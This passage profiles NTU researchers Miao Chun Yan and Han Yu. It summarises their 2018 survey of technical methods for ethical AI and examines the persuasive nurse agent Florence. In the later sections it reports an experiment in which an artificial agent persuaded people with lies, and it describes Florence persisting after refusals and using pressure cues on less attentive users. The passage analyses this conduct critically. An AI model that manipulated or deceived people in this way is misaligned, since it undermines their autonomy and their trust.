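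Yu is a tenured associate professor at CCDS. He works mainly on federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. According to his staff page, *Yu, Han (于涵)*, he earned his NTU doctorate in 2014, held a postdoctoral fellowship at LILY from 2015 to 2018 and then joined the faculty. He worked with Miao on the butterfly and on the task-allocation method in SmartHS.

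Yu was probably not Miao's doctoral student, at least officially. The catalogue record for his thesis, *Situation-aware trust management in multi-agent systems* (Yu, 2014), lists only Leung in the field that NTU seems to use for supervisors. The record for Weng Jian Shu's *Building robust trust model for multi-agent systems* (2008) lists Miao in that field. Miao may still have helped to supervise Yu, since Leung's post was in Canada and Miao was already writing papers with Yu at NTU.

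The fourth collaborator, Chin Jing Jih, is a geriatrician and the founding director of the geriatric centre at LILY's partner, Tan Tock Seng Hospital. In August 2025 he was deputy chief of the National Healthcare Group, which runs public hospitals and clinics in Singapore. NTU Singapore credits Miao, Chin and Leung with leading the development of ADL+.

### How the survey sorts research on AI ethics

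*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reviewed technical methods for making AI systems behave ethically. Its six authors are, in order, Yu, Shen, Miao, Leung, Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Qiang Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They almost certainly presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The paper names no venue, but *Han Yu's Homepage* lists a talk on ethical AI at that conference on 19 July 2018.

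Most earlier surveys had covered the psychological, social and legal sides of the subject. According to Yu and colleagues, the latest technical survey dated from 2006 and dealt only with agents that decide alone. They distinguish three approaches to ethics:

- **Consequentialist:** the agent compares the likely results of its options and chooses the morally best one.
- **Deontological:** the agent respects duties, obligations and rights.
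- **Virtue-based:** the agent acts and thinks according to values such as bravery or justice.

They then sort 20 publications into four categories. Eight of the 20 are about decisions by a single agent.

**Exploring ethical dilemmas.** Before designers can build an ethical system, they need to know which dilemmas it will face and what people think about them. The Moral Machine, a website from MIT, asks visitors what a self-driving car should do if it malfunctions and every option will hurt somebody. It had about 3 million participants by 2018. The choices vary in the number of lives at stake, the ages of the people and whether they are obeying the law, among other things. People generally prefer the car to save more lives, but they are more likely to want other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger for this than to want their own car to do so. Yu and colleagues warn that what people report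 in a survey often differs from what they do.

**Decisions by a single agent.** The program MoralDM combines fixed rules with past examples. The rules protect values that the agent must not violate whatever the benefit, for example by banning murder. For other decisions, the program looks for similar cases that people have already resolved. Comparing a new case with every old one becomes too slow as cases accumulate, so a later version searches only those with a similar structure.

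Another method in this category, ethics shaping, needs no hand-written moral rules. It applies to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, and uses records of human behaviour to add rewards for ethical choices and penalties for unethical ones. For example, a delivery robot that earns points for speed might lose points for pushing through a crowd. The method assumes that most of the recorded behaviour is ethical. If most drivers in the records break the speed limit, a self-driving car could learn that speeding is acceptable.

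**Collective decisions.** One system uses answers from the Moral Machine to build a model of each participant's preferences, then combines these into a single model that can "vote" on new dilemmas. It relies on a property called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In this invented example, a car can swerve left (L), swerve right (R) or brake (B):

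| Ranking with L above R | Support | Same ranking with L and R exchanged | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, B | 30% | R, L, B | 20% |
| L, B, R | 15% | R, B, L | 10% |
| B, L, R | 15% | B, R, L | 10% |

L has more support than R in every row, so it swap-dominates R. The same comparison with B also favours L, with one tie, so the car swerves left. This property lets the system decide quickly, but the decision may still be wrong because it reflects any bias in who visited the website and how honestly they answered.

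The category **ethics in human-AI interaction** covers agents that influence people or respond to them emotionally. In one design, an agent checks its own actions and those of others against a set of moral values. If an action it plans would violate a value, it registers "shame", which lowers that action's priority. If another agent violates a value, it registers "reproach" and trusts that agent less. Both terms are labels for changes in the program's settings, and the design does not depend on the agent feeling anything.

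### What the survey recommends

Yu and colleagues want researchers to collect moral judgements from more cultures and to study how AI affects different societies, because questionnaires alone are unreliable. They also recommend teaching ethics in AI courses. In their view, AI researchers are used to comparing outcomes and know less about duties and virtues.

Another recommendation is that AI systems should be able to explain their decisions in ethical terms. How much they should explain depends on the purpose. A full account helps an investigator trace a decision afterwards, but it may overwhelm a user who has to act quickly.

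Their most unusual concern is that people may exploit an ethical machine. For example, a child could disable an autonomous gun by painting over its sensors, because the gun would classify the child as a non-combatant and the paint as harmless. They suggest that designers use game theory to plan for such behaviour.

In the 2018 survey, Miao and her co-authors called for rules on who is responsible when AI causes harm, and for a single global regulatory framework "as soon as possible". They wanted these because technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons were already arriving. They thought public anxiety about AI was largely an overreaction and that human-level AI was still decades away. They wrote this before large language models came into wide use.

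### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Miao's virtual nurse Florence, which encourages older people to exercise, is difficult to judge under the survey's last category because someone who agrees to exercise may have received useful encouragement or given in to pressure. Yu and colleagues cite Florence as an example of a persuasive agent but do not assess whether its methods are ethical.

For AI that tries to change behaviour, they suggest starting from the Belmont Report, a set of principles from 1978 for research on human behaviour. They draw three requirements from it:

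- **Autonomy:** people keep their free will when they use the technology.
- **Benefit:** the benefits outweigh the risks.
- **Fairness:** the benefits and risks do not fall unequally on people because of their race, gender, religion or other background.

The first requirement separates persuasion from manipulation. An agent has to meet all three, so improving somebody's health would not by itself justify the method.

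It is unclear whether Florence meets the autonomy requirement. The program keeps trying after a refusal, and it uses cues such as authority and scarcity only on people who seem less willing or able to think about the message, who may also be the least likely to notice a weak argument. "Free will" is too vague a standard to decide such cases. Florence's program would record a success both when a woman starts walking because her friend walks, which is probably a free choice, and when she agrees only to end the conversation, which is not.

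The benefits are also uncertain. Exercise is good for most older people, but the wrong kind could injure someone with poor balance. Without data on whether Florence's listeners exercised more, the benefits are hard to weigh against the risks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring benefits and risks is an unsolved problem.

Florence also raises a fairness problem because it adapts to each person's motivation and ability. This may make its messages easier to follow, but people who find arguments difficult could get less information about why they should exercise.

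The main persuasion experiment covered in the survey does not resolve these questions. Oliviero Stock and colleagues gave participants a version of the trolley problem in which they could save five people by pushing a bystander onto a railway track. Either a person in the role of station master or an artificial agent tried to persuade them, using an emotional appeal, an argument about the number of lives saved, or a lie. Participants had a strong prejudice against the artificial agent. Arguments and lies worked better than emotional appeals.

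These results are about which methods work and don't settle which are acceptable. Yu and colleagues conclude that designers should consider a listener's personality, ethical attitudes and expertise when choosing a strategy. That could make an agent more considerate, but it could also help it find a person's weak points. The researchers do not conclude from the study that agents should be banned from lying, although a lie seems hard to reconcile with the listener's autonomy.

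The survey gives designers reasonable questions to ask but does not settle Florence's case. A more practical test would be whether people still agree once they know how the program chose its message, and whether the program stops when asked. With Florence, there should be time to explain this, since a decision to take up walking is rarely urgent. NTU Singapore lists both persuasive AI and ethical AI in LILY's research programme, but does not explain how ethical AI should limit persuasive AI.

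### Miao's own statements

The survey is weak evidence of Miao's personal views. She is the third of six authors, most of the paper describes other people's research, and it does not identify who wrote which part. The subject seems to have been closer to Yu's interests than to hers. He gave the 2018 conference talk and another talk on AI ethics in 2021, and an older version of his staff page lists "AI-powered ethical crowd-computing" as one of his two main research areas. Miao shares responsibility for the paper's call for global regulation, but there is no sign that she has campaigned for it.

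In her own statements, Miao usually emphasises dignity, independence and design around the user. In a 2025 GovInsider interview, *Prof Miao Chun Yan, College of Computing and Data Science*, she said that LILY develops its technology with older people, carers and medical experts. She said the year's unexpected lesson was that designing with empathy "matters more than advanced algorithms".

She also described a woman living alone whose home sensors helped detect an early decline in her health. The woman told the team she now felt safe in her home. Miao's dream project is a national network of homes, clinics and public spaces, connected by AI agents, that would detect health risks early.

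Such a network would need a lot of personal data. In 2017 Miao told OpenGov Asia that AI could analyse data from games and household sensors to help doctors, relatives and community volunteers. She did not discuss in either interview how people would consent to this or who should be allowed to see the results, though LILY lists privacy among the aims of its smart-home research.

GovInsider also asked how she had measured how well her most important project of the year built public trust. She chose ADL+ and described its effects on cognition and well-being, but gave no measure of trust. She said its results after six months "surpass" those of comparable two-year studies. NTU made the weaker claim that the results were equivalent, and the published trial supports neither claim.

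Miao does not seem to have given her own position on AI regulation, catastrophic risks from AI or the ethics of persuasive agents in any interview, talk or single-author paper up to 2026. Her seat on the international engineering academies' working group on AI could lead to a statement on some of these subjects, but she represents Singapore's academy there.
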